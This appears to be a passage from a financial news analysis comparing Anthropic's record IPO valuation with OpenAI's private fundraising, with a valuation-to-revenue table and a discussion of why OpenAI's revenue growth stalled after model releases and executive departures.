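Anthropic listed on November 19, about two months later than the earliest date the press had expected. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO. The offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, slightly less than expected, according to Landymore. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day and dropped below the offer price within a week, but on December 4 they were 45 percent above it, which valued Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion.

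OpenAI still planned to list in 2027. Huxiu gives the first half of the year, which matches what Altman told staff in June, but Forlini says only "sometime in 2027". OpenAI had not announced a share price or a date.

In the meantime, OpenAI was trying to raise money privately. 卓 and 陈, citing the Journal, report that it was seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47 percent above its March valuation of $852 billion. It had originally wanted $30 billion and, according to the Financial Times, had also lowered its asking valuation. By November 6 it had raised only about $11 billion. The March figure remained the last valuation from a completed funding round.

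Anthropic's listing gave investors a comparison for OpenAI's price. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. The table compares each company's valuation with four times its revenue for that quarter.

| | Valuation | Third-quarter revenue, times four | Valuation divided by that revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, at the price it was seeking | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion | 31 |
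| Anthropic, at its offer price | $1.5 trillion | $68 billion | 22 |
| Anthropic, on December 4 | $2.2 trillion | $68 billion | 32 |

OpenAI was seeking about the same valuation per dollar of revenue as Anthropic had on the stock market in December. Investors had reasons to offer less. OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter was $13.5 billion, which Landymore notes is more than Anthropic's total operating losses to date. OpenAI's growth had also stalled, and shares in a private company are harder to sell. At the multiple investors paid in Anthropic's IPO, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion, hardly more than in March.

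The comparison is crude, partly because the two companies may count sales through cloud providers differently. But it offers a simple explanation for the slow funding round that doesn't involve the August departures. Forlini points out that Anthropic's success could still help OpenAI, because it shows that stock market investors will pay a high price for an AI developer.

### Growth, the stall and the exits

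OpenAI's enterprise run rate had risen 50 percent in the third quarter by August 19, according to Friar's slides, and it had doubled by the end of September. That means it grew by another third in the six weeks after Dresser was replaced. This growth can't all be credited to Rajic, because he had been in the job for only five weeks by then and many of the large contracts signed in September must have come from Dresser's team.

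The product is a more likely cause. OpenAI released GPT-6 in September, and by mid-month businesses were spending more on its Astra version than on Anthropic's Fable, according to Ramp's data, which Forlini cites. Customers who pay by use can spend more on a better model the same day, without a new contract or a salesperson.

The Journal's sources blamed the stall mainly on GPT-6.2, which disappointed many early testers. One told OpenAI that he "genuinely hated" parts of it, although he praised its ability to operate a computer. Huxiu reports that the model accounted for 5.9 percent of API spending, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, when its revenue had already been flat for about six weeks. The model may explain why growth did not resume, but neither it nor Google's Neon and Amazon's Ergo, competing models released even later,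 can explain why growth stopped in October.

The departures probably do not explain the shortfall. Consumers as well as companies increased their spending by less than OpenAI had expected, and ChatGPT subscribers would not notice a change of sales chief. Lightcap, Dresser and Malone also did not build the models. The data centers OpenAI was planning when Malone left will not open for years, so his departure could not have caused a shortage of computing power in the autumn.

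The departures may have hurt enterprise sales somewhat, because customers due to sign large contracts in October or November were probably negotiating them while the sales leaders were leaving. OpenAI has not published figures for new contracts in those months, so outsiders cannot check this.

Even a clear drop in new contracts would not show that Dresser's departure hurt sales, because competition with Anthropic may have caused both the drop and Brockman's change of sales leadership. By late autumn OpenAI was trying to win back some business from Anthropic. It expanded its partnerships with Amazon's cloud business and Salesforce, and reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor.
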